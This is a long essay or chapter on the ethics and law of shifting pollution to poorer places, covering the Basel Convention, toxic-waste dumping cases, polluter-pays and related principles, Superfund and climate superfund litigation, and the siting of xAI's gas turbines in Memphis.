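Johnson and colleagues go too far when they call deaths from pollution "nearly nonexistent" in developing countries because people there rarely live long enough to die from it. Polluted air kills infants as well as old people. By their own figures, life expectancy in these countries rose from 40 years in 1950 to 63 in 2000, so a child exposed to a slow-acting carcinogen at the start of that period had a growing chance of living long enough to develop cancer from it. If the trade makes a country richer, as they expect, this excuse for the pollution will stop applying as people live longer.

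The options also usually include a cleaner plant. Suppose a filter costing $2 million a year would remove 90 percent of the plant's risk. In the rich city it would prevent $9 million of harm a year, so regulators require it. In the poor city it would prevent only $900,000, so by the same reasoning it isn't worth installing. A company that moves its plant from the rich city to the poor one saves the $2 million a year, and expected deaths rise from one every ten years to one every year.

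The philosopher Henry Shue objected to moves of this kind in *Exporting Hazards* (1981). He held that no institution has a right to harm people to keep its production costs down. He also thought a company could not excuse itself by pointing to the host country's weak rules, because poor countries compete for investment and the only country to require filters might lose the plant to its neighbour.

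The harms Shue had in mind were much worse than the small risks that rich countries also let companies leave in place to save money. If his principle banned all risk, it would close every factory. The damage to asbestos workers was physical, life-threatening, irreversible and likely. They could not foresee or detect it, but could have with proper information and medical care. A shared minimum standard against hazards of that kind would leave poor countries free to compete on wages. It might still drive a plant away from some of them, which is a real loss. In the example, though, the filter costs $2 million, and the rich city values getting rid of an unfiltered plant at $10 million, so there should often be enough money for both a filter and a payment.

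### Can a deal that helps both sides be unjust?

The company might pay the exposed people themselves, tell them everything and leave them better off. Many philosophers would still call the deal exploitation if it took advantage of those people's poverty. But the company had no duty to come at all, and if staying away is permissible, it is hard to explain how coming and helping a little could be worse.

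*Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019) explains how multinational companies can wrong the people they employ in terrible conditions. It accepts the usual defence of sweatshops that a voluntary, mutually beneficial deal is no worse than no deal, but argues that companies already owe the global poor something. If I owe you $10 and offer you $4 for a day's work, you may be right to take it, but I have still wronged you. Applied to pollution, the argument depends on whether rich countries or their companies have such a debt, for example because unjust institutions help keep the people accepting the pollution poor. Where unjust institutions do this, the low price for accepting pollution is partly a result of the injustice.

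Showing that a deal is wrong wouldn't settle what the law should do. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci defends the view that a deal can be wrong even though outsiders should allow it, because stopping it would take away the poorer party's best option. This seems right for some polluting factories. A government can let one open but require a filter, and critics can still say the company should have paid more.

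### Do dirty industries move to poorer countries?

The pollution haven hypothesis is that freer trade shifts dirty production from countries with strict environmental rules to poorer ones with lax rules. Levinson (2023) reviews the evidence in *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?* and mostly rejects the hypothesis. Rich countries' imports have shifted towards cleaner industries, and he finds no good evidence that regulation causes outsourcing. But factories in poor countries emit more than similar factories in rich ones, so even balanced trade in the same goods causes more pollution in poor countries.

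Taylor (2022), in *Is Globalization Environmentally Friendly?*, describes the trend differently, citing his work with Copeland and Shapiro for the claim that rich countries increasingly outsource pollution to poorer ones. The disagreement may be partly about whether to measure dirty industries' share of imports or the total value of what they supply. If a country's imports grow from $100 billion to $300 billion while the share from dirty industries falls from 40 to 30 percent, dirty imports still rise from $40 billion to $90 billion.

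Regulation does seem to have some effect at the margin. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, found that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose fastest also had the largest increases in net imports. More recently, *Exporting Pollution* tracked multinational companies' carbon dioxide emissions and found that those based in strict countries polluted in countries with weaker policies, mainly in response to tighter rules at home. This shows that companies will relocate emissions, but it is weaker evidence about hazards that harm the neighbours, because carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released. Pollution control is usually a small part of a factory's costs, and wages, transport and raw materials could still decide where most factories go.

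Shapiro (2022) argues in *Why Are Developing Countries Polluted?* that clean industries depend more than dirty ones on banks, courts and skilled workers, which may be one reason poor countries specialise in dirty industries. A maker of hydraulic pumps, for example, pollutes far less than a maker of plasterboard but needs a good financial system more, because it has few assets to offer a bank as security. If Shapiro is right, stronger institutions would attract cleaner industry even without stricter environmental rules. They would also make paid trades in pollution easier to defend, because where courts can't reliably enforce an ordinary business contract, the people beside a plant have little hope of collecting the compensation it promised them.

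## How does the law treat waste exported to poorer countries?

The Basel Convention, a treaty adopted in 1989, allows hazardous waste to cross a border only if the receiving country's government has agreed in writing. This rule is called prior informed consent. Since 2019, an amendment has barred many rich countries from sending such waste to poorer ones, even if the poorer country agrees.

### Three shipments

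In 1986 the cargo ship Khian Sea left Philadelphia with about 14,000 tons of ash from the city's incinerators. Several countries turned it away. Around the start of 1988 the crew unloaded some 4,000 tons on a beach at Gonaïves, Haiti, with papers that described the ash as fertiliser. The government ordered them to take it back, but they left without it, and the ash still on board ended up in the ocean.

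Later in 1988, Nigerians discovered that Italian businessmen had been storing thousands of drums of toxic waste in a yard in the port of Koko. The drums held nearly 4,000 tons, including PCBs like those in Warren County. The yard's owner had rented it out for about $100 a month without knowing what the drums contained. Nigeria made Italy take the waste back. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* attributes the treaty to international outrage over exports like these.

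The treaty did not prevent a worse case in August 2006. The commodity trader Trafigura had refined petroleum products with caustic soda aboard a chartered ship, the Probo Koala, and needed to dispose of the residue. A company in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, took it for $17,000, according to Mano Reporters, and dumped it at a landfill and around ten other sites in the city. *When commodity traders get caught*, by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, puts the toll at 17 deaths and 100,000 poisonings. The deaths are disputed. *I Coast 'toxic deaths a myth'*, a list of coverage from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, includes that headline and news that Trafigura was fined €1 million for exporting the waste illegally.

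In February 2007 Trafigura settled with the Ivorian government, reportedly for 95 billion CFA francs (about €145 million). In return, the government gave up any future claims against the company in Ivorian courts. Only a handful of families received compensation, according to Amnesty International's *Protecting the environment and people's right to health against actions by corporates* (2024), although about 30,000 residents got a separate settlement of about £30 million through a lawsuit in London.

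### How consent works

The current text of the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (InforMEA) requires a company to complete a set procedure before its waste leaves port.

1. The company checks whether the treaty covers its waste. "Waste" means anything that people dispose of, intend to dispose of, or must dispose of under national law. It is hazardous if it belongs to a listed category and has a dangerous property, such as being toxic or flammable, or if the law of the exporting, importing or transit country defines it as hazardous. Household waste and incinerator ash are on a separate list of "other wastes" and go through the same procedure.
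2. The exporting government notifies the importing country and every transit country in writing, or makes the company do so. The notice must state clearly how the shipment would affect health and the environment, in a language the importing country accepts.
3. The importing government consents, refuses or asks for more information. It can attach conditions. Transit countries that belong to the treaty have 60 days to reply.
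4. The exporting government lets the waste leave only once it has confirmation of the written consent, and of a contract between the exporter and the disposal company that specifies environmentally sound management. This means taking "all practicable steps" to protect people and the environment.
5. Everyone who takes charge of the waste signs a document that travels with it, and the disposal company reports when it has received the waste and when it has finished.

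Even if the importing country consents, the exporting government must stop a shipment if it has reason to believe that the waste will be mishandled, and it can't transfer this responsibility to the importing country. Exports are also supposed to take place only if the exporting country lacks suitable facilities, the importing country needs the waste as raw material for recycling, or the shipment meets other criteria that members agree on. A lower price abroad, which was central to the efficiency argument for this trade, is therefore not meant to be enough to justify an export.

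A shipment is illegal if there was no notice or consent, if someone got the consent by fraud, if the cargo doesn't match its papers, or if someone deliberately dumps it. When the exporter or the waste's producer is at fault, the exporting country has 30 days from learning of the shipment to take it back or, if that is impracticable, have it disposed of properly some other way. When the importer or disposal company is at fault, the importing country has to deal with the waste. An exporter therefore has a reason to blame its local partner, and a poor country may be left with a clean-up it can't afford.

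The procedure is also slow. In June 2026, officials from 147 member countries met in Geneva to discuss improvements, according to Down To Earth's *Basel Convention advances work on e-waste, textiles, hazardous waste*. Tanzania, speaking for the African countries, asked for clearer rules on how long to wait for an answer and when silence can count as consent. At present, silence counts as consent only for transit countries that have waived the need for written consent. Extending this rule to importing countries would speed up harmless shipments, but would also let waste in wherever an environment ministry had too few staff to reply.

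The treaty has several gaps. It excludes radioactive waste that falls under other international controls, and waste from the normal running of ships if another agreement covers its discharge. On liability, it commits members only to work towards rules. They adopted a liability protocol in 1999, but too few countries have ratified it to bring it into force, so people harmed by imported waste have to rely on national courts.

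The United States, the largest country outside the treaty, has signed but never ratified it, whereas 191 parties have, according to Mondaq's *Basel Convention Parties To Review Options For Addressing Waste Textiles At OEWG-15*. Members may trade covered waste with the United States only under a separate agreement with standards at least as sound as the treaty's. This rule binds only members, so a poor member country that accepts American waste without such an agreement breaks the treaty, while the United States does not and has no duty under the treaty to take the waste back.

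### From consent to prohibition

Developing countries wanted a total ban in 1989, while most developed countries preferred to move gradually, according to Blaney's *To Trade or Not to Trade*. They settled on the consent procedure as a compromise, and governments have since added prohibitions and further consent rules.

| Agreement | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention | 1992 | No export without the importing government's written consent |
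| Bamako Convention | 1998 | African members must ban imports of hazardous waste from outside Africa |
| Ban Amendment to the Basel Convention | 2019 | Members in the OECD or the European Union, and Liechtenstein, must ban exports of hazardous waste to all other countries |
| Plastic waste amendments | 2021 | Consent required for most mixed or dirty plastic waste |
| Electronic waste amendments | 2025 | Consent required for non-hazardous electronic waste too |

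African governments adopted the Bamako Convention in January 1991. Its ban covers radioactive waste and products withdrawn for health or environmental reasons, according to Basel Action Network's *Bamako Convention* (1991). Modern Diplomacy's *Bamako Convention* (2020) reports that only 29 of 54 African countries had ratified it by February 2020. Côte d'Ivoire was already a member when the Probo Koala arrived.

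The Ban Amendment dates from 1995 but took 24 years to come into force, partly because members disagreed about how many ratifications it needed. It binds only the countries that have accepted it (Basel Convention, *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*), and InforMEA lists 104 of them. When the amendment reached the ratification threshold in 2019, the countries that had not ratified it included the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea, India and Brazil (Agence Europe, *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries*, 2019).

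The amendment sorts countries by OECD membership, not by their ability to handle waste. Germany may not send hazardous waste to Singapore, a rich country outside the OECD, but it may send the same waste to Mexico, an OECD member, if Mexico consents. The amendment also covers only hazardous waste, so under the treaty Germany can still send dirty household plastic to a poor country that agrees to take it, although European law is stricter.

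The procedure used to cover electronic waste only if it was hazardous, so exporters had a reason to classify old computers as non-hazardous. The 2025 amendments largely remove that reason, but Ansari (2026), in *Solving the Wrong Problem?*, objects that they apply only once a device has become waste and do not change how manufacturers design it. The treaty also requires members to minimise the waste they generate, as the activists who favour source reduction would want, but only "taking into account social, technological and economic aspects", which gives governments wide discretion.

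Used clothing may be the next waste to come under the consent procedure. African countries want this because exporters send them damaged clothes as second-hand goods. Qatar argues that countries should first improve their capacity to manage textile waste. Members will discuss the question in Panama City in April 2027.

### Did the rules reduce the trade?

The most careful test found almost no effect. In *Waste of Effort?*, Kellenberg and Levinson (2013) used customs records for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008 and added up trade in 60 categories of waste and scrap. They started from a standard model that predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them.

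In an initial estimate, rich countries that had ratified the ban shipped about a third less waste to poorer countries than the model otherwise predicted. But countries whose exports were already falling may have been more willing to ratify. When Kellenberg and Levinson compared each pair of countries before and after ratification, and controlled for anything that changed in either country from year to year, the estimated reduction shrank to about 15 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They found no sign that exporters had evaded the ban by routing waste through rich countries that hadn't ratified it.

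Their results differed when they looked only at the 20 categories most likely to be hazardous. After a poorer country ratified the ban, its imports of this waste from rich countries were 44 percent lower. Kellenberg and Levinson think such countries were acting in their own interest and may not have needed a treaty to do so. In the same categories, trade between two countries was 48 percent higher once both had joined the original convention. This may be because members can trade with one another but generally not with outsiders. If so, the increase doesn't show that the convention failed.

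The study relies on customs categories, which are only a rough guide to what the treaty covers. A crushed car, for example, counts as scrap metal whether or not anyone has drained its oil. Together, the 60 categories had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the figures countries reported under the treaty. The data also end eleven years before the ban took effect internationally, although most countries that ratified early had already put it into their own law. Finally, tonnage doesn't show how the waste was treated. If requiring consent led companies to send the same amount to safer plants, the treaty would have succeeded without changing these figures. The study is therefore good evidence against a large drop in recorded exports, but it provides little evidence about whether the trade became safer.

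Experience with plastics and electronics since then is also discouraging. When China stopped accepting most plastic waste in 2018, exporters sent much of it to Southeast Asia instead. Bangladesh has become a net importer of electronic waste even though it belongs to the Basel Convention and has its own national rules, according to Eco-Business' *Bangladesh's e-waste burden grows as illegal imports surge*. Neither case shows what would have happened without the treaty.

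### Can a government consent for its people?

A country's right to refuse waste gives it less bargaining power when another country will accept it. Suppose a company would save $10 million by exporting a load of waste that would do $3 million of harm in either of two poor countries. If only one country could take the waste, it could hold out for almost $10 million, but when both can, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is barely above $3 million. Neither government is forced to agree, yet the company keeps nearly all of the $7 million gain.

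A ban would end the trade, so neither country would get any of that gain. An agreed minimum price of, say, $8 million would do better. Weak bargaining power by itself is therefore a reason to set terms together, but not necessarily to ban the trade.

The case for prohibition is stronger when the officials who consent don't bear the harm. Suppose they count only $1 million of the $3 million in harm, because the rest falls on people with no political influence. The price can then fall to just over $1 million, and the country loses almost $2 million on a deal its government accepted. A minimum price would help the treasury, but the money might never reach the people living beside the dump.

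After the dumping in Abidjan, the government reached a settlement, but most victims got nothing from it. In September 2023 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held that Côte d'Ivoire had violated its people's rights to life, health, a satisfactory environment, information and an effective remedy. It found that the state owed people information before, during and after the dumping. The Basel Convention doesn't require this. Its notices go from one government to another, and a government can consent without telling the people who will live beside the waste. The court ordered a compensation scheme and an independent inquiry. Leigh Day, the law firm that represented claimants in London, writes in *Trafigura Clients* that the government is unlikely to comply, because Côte d'Ivoire has withdrawn from the arrangement under which campaign groups had sued it.

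Critics of prohibition consider it paternalistic for rich countries to decide which trades are good for poor ones. *Trashing Free Trade*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that controls cut developing countries off from useful materials and from the growth that would pay for environmental protection. The charge of paternalism is weak as a complaint about the ban's origins, because developing countries demanded a ban and most rich ones resisted it. It also doesn't fit a country that closes its own border to waste, since that country is making the choice itself.

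The complaint of paternalism is stronger when the Ban Amendment affects countries that never accepted it. An Indian recycler with a modern plant can't buy hazardous scrap from Germany, even though India's government has not ratified the ban and might welcome the business. One reply is that Germany is regulating its own companies, and a state may refuse to let them endanger foreigners. But that reply works only where there is a real danger, and the amendment applies whether or not the plant is safe. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, so a ban isn't paternalistic when it protects residents from a deal that their officials made. The ban is therefore easiest to defend for countries where residents can't hold officials to account and hardest to defend for those with safe plants and accountable governments, but the treaty's list of countries doesn't distinguish between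 them.

### False labels

Requiring an importing country's consent doesn't protect it if the notice is false or never sent. In June 2013, ten containers from Canada reached Manila declared as compressed plastic scrap, but inspectors found mixed, unsorted plastic. More than thirteen years later, on 26 August 2026, a Manila court convicted the importer and sentenced the business owner to between 12 and 20 years in prison, according to Daily Tribune's *Trader convicted over hazardous waste imports from Canada* (2026). It acquitted two customs brokers because prosecutors hadn't proved that they knew about the waste. Canada took back 69 containers from the wider series of shipments in 2019, about six years after the first ones arrived.

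Customs services run a joint operation each year, called Demeter, to catch such shipments. In autumn 2025 they stopped more than 15,509 tonnes of waste worldwide, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canada prevents illegal export of over one million kilograms of waste* (2026). Canadian officers intercepted 59 containers before export. In the 2026 operation, customs officers made 575 seizures, 40.6 percent more than the year before, but caught slightly less waste, 14,271 tonnes (Fakti.bg's *Customs officials seize more than 4.4 tonnes of fluorinated gases*). Seizures may rise because of more smuggling or better inspection, so we can't tell from these figures whether the illegal trade is growing.

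A false label can get waste past a ban as well as past a consent system, though people who favour prohibition often cite mislabelling as a reason to distrust consent. A complete ban does make inspection simpler. Malaysia began enforcing one on electronic waste in April 2026, according to Eco-Business' *Malaysia tightens fight against toxic trade with e-waste ban*. An officer there who finds old circuit boards no longer has to work out whether they are hazardous or whether anyone approved the shipment. Someone still has to open the container, and the receiving country is better off if that happens before the ship leaves, as it did in Canada.

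## Who should pay: polluters, beneficiaries or those most able?

The Basel Convention's members wrote rules on who should pay for damage from exported waste but never brought them into force, so that question remains largely open. Political theorists usually consider three answers. The polluter pays principle assigns a cost to those who caused it, the beneficiary pays principle to those who gained from the activity that caused it, and the ability to pay principle to those best able to bear it. Most of the recent debate is about climate change, but the same principles apply to a leaking landfill.

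### The case for each principle

The polluter-pays principle began as economic advice. In its *Guiding Principles Concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972), the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended that polluters bear the cost of the pollution controls their governments required. If governments paid instead, polluting goods would be too cheap and trade would favour subsidised companies. On this reading, the charge gives companies an incentive to pollute less by making prices include the harm, and it works regardless of who receives the money.

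The principle can also mean a duty to repair. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, calls it a historical principle, under which anyone who causes pollution is morally responsible for dealing with the costs to others. Henry Shue, who had earlier objected to the export of hazards, defended a similar duty in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999). He argued that those who gain an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should later carry extra burdens at least equal to that advantage. This duty holds even if the charge would not change anyone's behaviour.

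A tax on emissions gives companies an incentive to pollute less, but it doesn't repair any damage if the revenue goes to tax cuts. Billing a company that closed its last factory years ago may pay for repairs, but it is too late to change how the company ran the factory.

The political theorist Daniel Butt defended the beneficiary-pays principle in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), arguing that people who sincerely condemn a wrong can't comfortably keep what they gained from it while its victims go uncompensated. One argument for the ability-to-pay principle is that paying a given sum reduces a rich person's welfare less than a poor person's. The principle is also practical, as Caney points out, because a government using it to pay for sea walls needs to know only what protection people need and who is richest, not whose emissions raised the sea.

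### Dividing a $100 million clean-up

Suppose a contaminated site will cost $100 million to clean up. A chemical firm caused 80 percent of the damage, and a company that dissolved decades ago caused the rest. The firm saved $50 million by dumping its waste instead of treating it. It kept $10 million of that as profit and passed on $40 million to its customers through lower prices. It is now nearly insolvent and can pay only $10 million. The customers together have $240 million to spare after meeting their needs. The site is in a rich state that has $1.8 billion to spare and neither caused the damage nor gained from it.

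| Share of the bill, in millions of dollars | Firm | Customers | State | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays, amount owed | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Polluter pays, amount the firm can pay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Beneficiary pays, up to each party's gain | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Ability to pay, in proportion to spare money | 0.5 | 11.7 | 87.8 | 0 |
| Caney's hybrid, on one reading | 10 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

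Under the polluter-pays principle, the right party pays, but this raises only a tenth of the money needed. Charging beneficiaries raises more, but if nobody has to give up more than they gained, it won't raise enough whenever pollution does more harm than good, and those cases most need a remedy. Charging those most able to pay covers the full cost, but the polluting firm pays almost nothing.

Caney combines the polluter-pays and ability-to-pay principles. Polluters pay first, unless paying would push them below a decent standard of living. Richer people cover what remains, and those whose wealth came from injustice owe more. A company has no standard of living to protect, so the firm pays its $10 million. The customers and the state must pay the remaining $90 million.

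Caney's hybrid is clear about what the firm owes, but it has no formula for dividing the $90 million between the customers and the state. The split depends on how much extra the customers owe for gaining from the dumping, assuming the dumping was unjust. In the table, the customers first give up their $40 million gain, and the two parties then split the remaining $50 million in proportion to what they have left. If each dollar gained from the dumping instead counted double when measuring ability to pay, the customers would owe about $12 million and the state about $78 million.

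In the same example, the incentive fails if the firm expects to be unable to pay the bill. A solvent firm expecting an $80 million bill would have spent the $50 million on treatment, but one expecting to have only $10 million when the bill arrived would have saved money by dumping. To influence that firm, a government has to collect in advance, for instance by requiring a deposit or insurance.

### Objections to the three principles

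The polluter pays principle requires tracing harm to its causes. Caney gives the example of Bangladesh, where one scientist expected the sea to rise by almost two metres by 2100, but attributed only 70 centimetres of that to human-caused climate change. It is hard to say what damage the 70 centimetres alone would do. Caney replies that this makes the principle hard to apply but does not make it wrong, and that attribution is improving. He also notes that applying any principle requires some of this knowledge, because even a rich country that wants to prevent further harm must know what causes it.

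A harder problem is that some polluters could not have known what they were doing. Caney considers five replies to this objection:

- Ignorance about greenhouse gases stopped being an excuse in the 1990s. This is true, but it doesn't cover earlier emissions.
- Before then, people had reason to suspect harm and should have taken precautions. Caney thinks that someone who only suspected harm should pay less than someone who knew, but sees no obvious way to decide how much less.
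- Emitters carried on after they learned the truth, so knowing earlier would not have stopped them. Caney answers that people who would have done wrong have still not done it.
- Polluters should pay even for harm they could not foresee, a rule called strict liability.
- They should do so only if they also benefited from the pollution.

The two readings of polluter pays lead to different answers to the second reply. If the payment is for repair, it seems reasonable to ask less of someone who had only a suspicion, but a discount is a mistake when the payment is meant as an incentive. A firm that sees a one-in-four chance of an $80 million clean-up already expects to pay $20 million on average. If the law also cut the eventual bill by three-quarters because the firm had been unsure, the expected cost would be only $5 million.

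Shue defended strict liability by distinguishing responsibility from punishment. It is unfair to punish people for effects they could not have foreseen, but people often have to put right damage they caused innocently. This argument is persuasive when the alternative is to leave the cost with the victims, who couldn't foresee the damage either and may have gained nothing, but less so when paying would ruin the polluter and a much richer party could pay instead.

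Some polluters no longer exist. The company in the example has dissolved, so nobody can bill it for its $20 million share. Many of the people whose coal burning contributed to climate change are dead. One response is to charge their countries instead, but this makes individuals pay for what strangers did before they were born. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, Caney (2005) observes that arguments about climate justice tend to switch between individuals and societies without settling which owes the debt.

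Under the beneficiary-pays principle, living people who are better off because of those emissions would pay instead. They can object that they never asked for the benefit. If a stranger paints my fence without asking, I don't owe him for the paint. Under the law on stolen goods, someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle generally has to return it but doesn't have to pay for the lock that the thief broke. This suggests that it is fair to ask the customers to give up their $40 million but not to cover damage beyond it. Even that may be too much if they spent the savings years ago in good faith. Customers who knew about the dumping have a weaker excuse.

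Caney has another objection to charging people for benefits from the distant past. Without industrialisation, different people would have met and had children, and those alive today would not have been born, so it is odd to say that industrialisation made them better off. The objection doesn't apply to adults who bought cheap goods last year. It is more serious for inherited wealth, though a defender can reply that a person's claim to an inheritance depends on where it came from, whether or not that person would have existed without industrialisation.

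The state in the example has the simplest complaint, since it did nothing and gained nothing. But if it refuses to pay, the people living beside the site will bear the harm, and they are just as innocent and less able to cope. A duty to help them doesn't imply that the state is to blame. A stronger objection is that companies will take more risks if they know a rich government will pay whenever they can't. This is a good reason to use up the polluter's assets before the state pays, as Caney's hybrid does here. In practice, the rich are also often the people who caused the problem or gained from it.

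### Superfund

The US law on contaminated sites roughly follows this order of payment. Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as Superfund, in 1980, after the discovery of the buried chemicals at Love Canal. The law makes four groups liable for a clean-up: the site's current owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the dumping happened, companies that arranged for disposal of their waste there, and hauliers who chose the site.

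Liability is strict, so the government doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Liability also covers dumping from before 1980 that was legal at the time. It is usually joint and several, so if there is no reasonable way to divide the harm, the government can recover the whole cost from any one liable party, which can then sue the others for their shares.

Suppose a third company, financially healthy, had sent 1 percent of the waste to the site in the example. If a court found the harm indivisible, the government could collect $10 million from the nearly insolvent firm and $90 million from this company. That is harsh, but somebody has to cover the shortfall, and this company at least contributed to the problem. The rule also gives companies a reason to care who else uses their landfill. In effect, it divides the bill among polluters by their ability to pay before anyone else is charged.

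Superfund has a trust fund for cases where no liable party can pay. According to Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026), the money comes from taxes on petroleum and chemical companies. These taxes charge an industry for damage that some of its members caused, so careful companies pay along with careless ones. The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers came to pay more of the cost. Congress restored the chemical tax from July 2022 and the petroleum tax from January 2023.

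### Sending oil companies the bill for climate change

In 2024, Vermont and New York passed laws that apply the Superfund model to the climate, imposing strict liability on companies whose fossil fuels account for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases. Vermont's law charges each company a share of the state's adaptation costs attributable to fuel it produced or refined from 1995 to 2024, according to NRDC's *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law*. New York's law covers 2000 to 2024 and fixes the total at $75 billion over 25 years, which companies would pay in proportion to their emissions (Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026)). A company responsible for 2 percent of the covered emissions would owe $1.5 billion, or $60 million a year. The money would pay for projects such as storm drains and stronger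 electric grids.

Starting the count in 1995 or 2000 largely avoids the problem of excusable ignorance. Oil companies are less obviously the polluters, since drivers and power stations burned most of the fuel. This makes little difference to an ongoing tax, because a charge on producers raises prices for drivers too. It matters when the money is for repair, because companies charged for 2005 can't pass the charge on to the people who bought petrol that year. Defenders of charging the companies can reply that they sold the fuel, profited from it and are far easier to find.

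Two federal judges have blocked New York's law. Brenda Sannes ruled on 31 August 2026 that the federal Clean Air Act pre-empts (overrides) it, and Kevin Castel agreed on 23 September. New York had argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating them. Sannes rejected that distinction, relying on a 2021 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Castel held that charging companies for their worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*. Both judges also thought that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy. New York filed notices of appeal on 23 October (The Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026)).

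New York's distinction between charging companies to fund repairs and charging them to change their behavior is partly right. No company can reduce what it emitted in 2005, so a charge for those emissions doesn't reward it for cutting production today. But a company that has paid once for past emissions will expect to be charged later for present ones, and that expectation may influence how much it produces.

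The rulings decide which government may charge the companies, not whether charging them is fair. Objections closer to fairness remain undecided. National Law Review's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) reports that Sannes did not need to rule on claims that the law violates due process, takes property or imposes an excessive fine.

Vermont's law was still in effect in October 2026, but its defenders face the same Second Circuit precedent. Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026) reported in September that the defenders expected a decision in the autumn.

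The US Supreme Court may settle much of this in Suncor v. Boulder, which it heard on 5 October. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want ExxonMobil and Suncor to pay for climate damage because the companies allegedly deceived the public about fossil fuels. Grist's *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change* (2026) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh said he saw no difference between ordering such damages and regulating emissions around the world. Boulder's lawyer denied that the suit aimed to reduce emissions, but also said it would make the companies "internalize a portion of the costs of their activities" (Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026)). Economists use that phrase to describe giving polluters an incentive to cut emissions, so it may have weakened his argument.

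*How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) reports that the Court had not ruled by 20 November. The Court could decide that the case reached it too early, which would leave the larger question open.

### Paying for harm and preventing it

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued an advisory opinion on states' obligations under international law concerning climate change. It held that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches its obligations may have to make full reparation to those it injures. This is closer to repair than to an incentive, but claimants must prove more than they would under Superfund. They must show a breach, not merely emissions, and a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and their losses. Ability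 to pay has a smaller role, since the Court expects more diligence from states with greater means. The opinion isn't binding and doesn't set what any particular country owes.

The three principles assign costs after harm has happened, or while people are trying to limit it. Unlike the Court's duty to prevent harm, they don't address whether anyone may take the risk in the first place. Caney's 2005 article explicitly sets aside how much climate change the world should prevent and how much it should adapt to, and covers only who should bear the costs.

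If the chemical firm had been rich and had promised to pay for the whole clean-up, it would have satisfied the polluter-pays principle, but its neighbours could still have objected to the poison in their water. The prospect of paying also doesn't always prevent the harm. If treating the waste had cost $90 million instead of $50 million, a firm expecting an $80 million bill would have dumped it and paid. That may be acceptable when money can restore what the firm damaged, but it is much harder to accept when people die. A large enough disaster could also wipe out the polluter's assets and kill the people it owed.

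## Do AI data centres repeat the siting pattern?

Data centres, where companies train and run AI models, are the part of AI's burden that falls on particular places. In the best-known dispute over one, the exhaust from its power plant drifts mainly over Black neighbourhoods. But *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026), the largest national study, found that data centres are not disproportionately located in poor or minority communities.

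### xAI's turbines

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX, built its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee. It is a few miles from Boxtown, where 90 percent of residents are Black and the median household income is $37,000, according to Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. Boxtown already had a history of chemical dumping and a Superfund site. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so xAI generated its own electricity with gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

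The NAACP's local chapter went to court over the Warren County landfill in 1982. In June 2025 lawyers for the NAACP gave notice that they would sue xAI, alleging that it had installed at least 35 gas turbines without permits. BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that a flight over the site on 15 June found 26. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI later removed 20 of the 35 and obtained permits for the other 15.

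For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company by letter that the turbines needed no air permits. It considered them "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The first ones arrived in August. On 10 March 2026 the state's permit board voted unanimously to approve 41 permanent turbines for the same site. Hundreds of people had denounced the project at a hearing in February, and no resident spoke for it in March, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

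The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 over the temporary turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports the complaint's figure of at least 27 turbines on 7 April. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the number at 59 in July, and the regulator's list reached 69 by the end of that month.

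Estimates of the pollution vary even more, partly because they refer to different sites and dates. Two research teams have also estimated the Southaven turbines' emissions. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds up emissions turbine by turbine, while *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite measurements of the plume. The table converts their hourly rates to US tons a year.

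| Turbines | Nitrogen oxides, US tons a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
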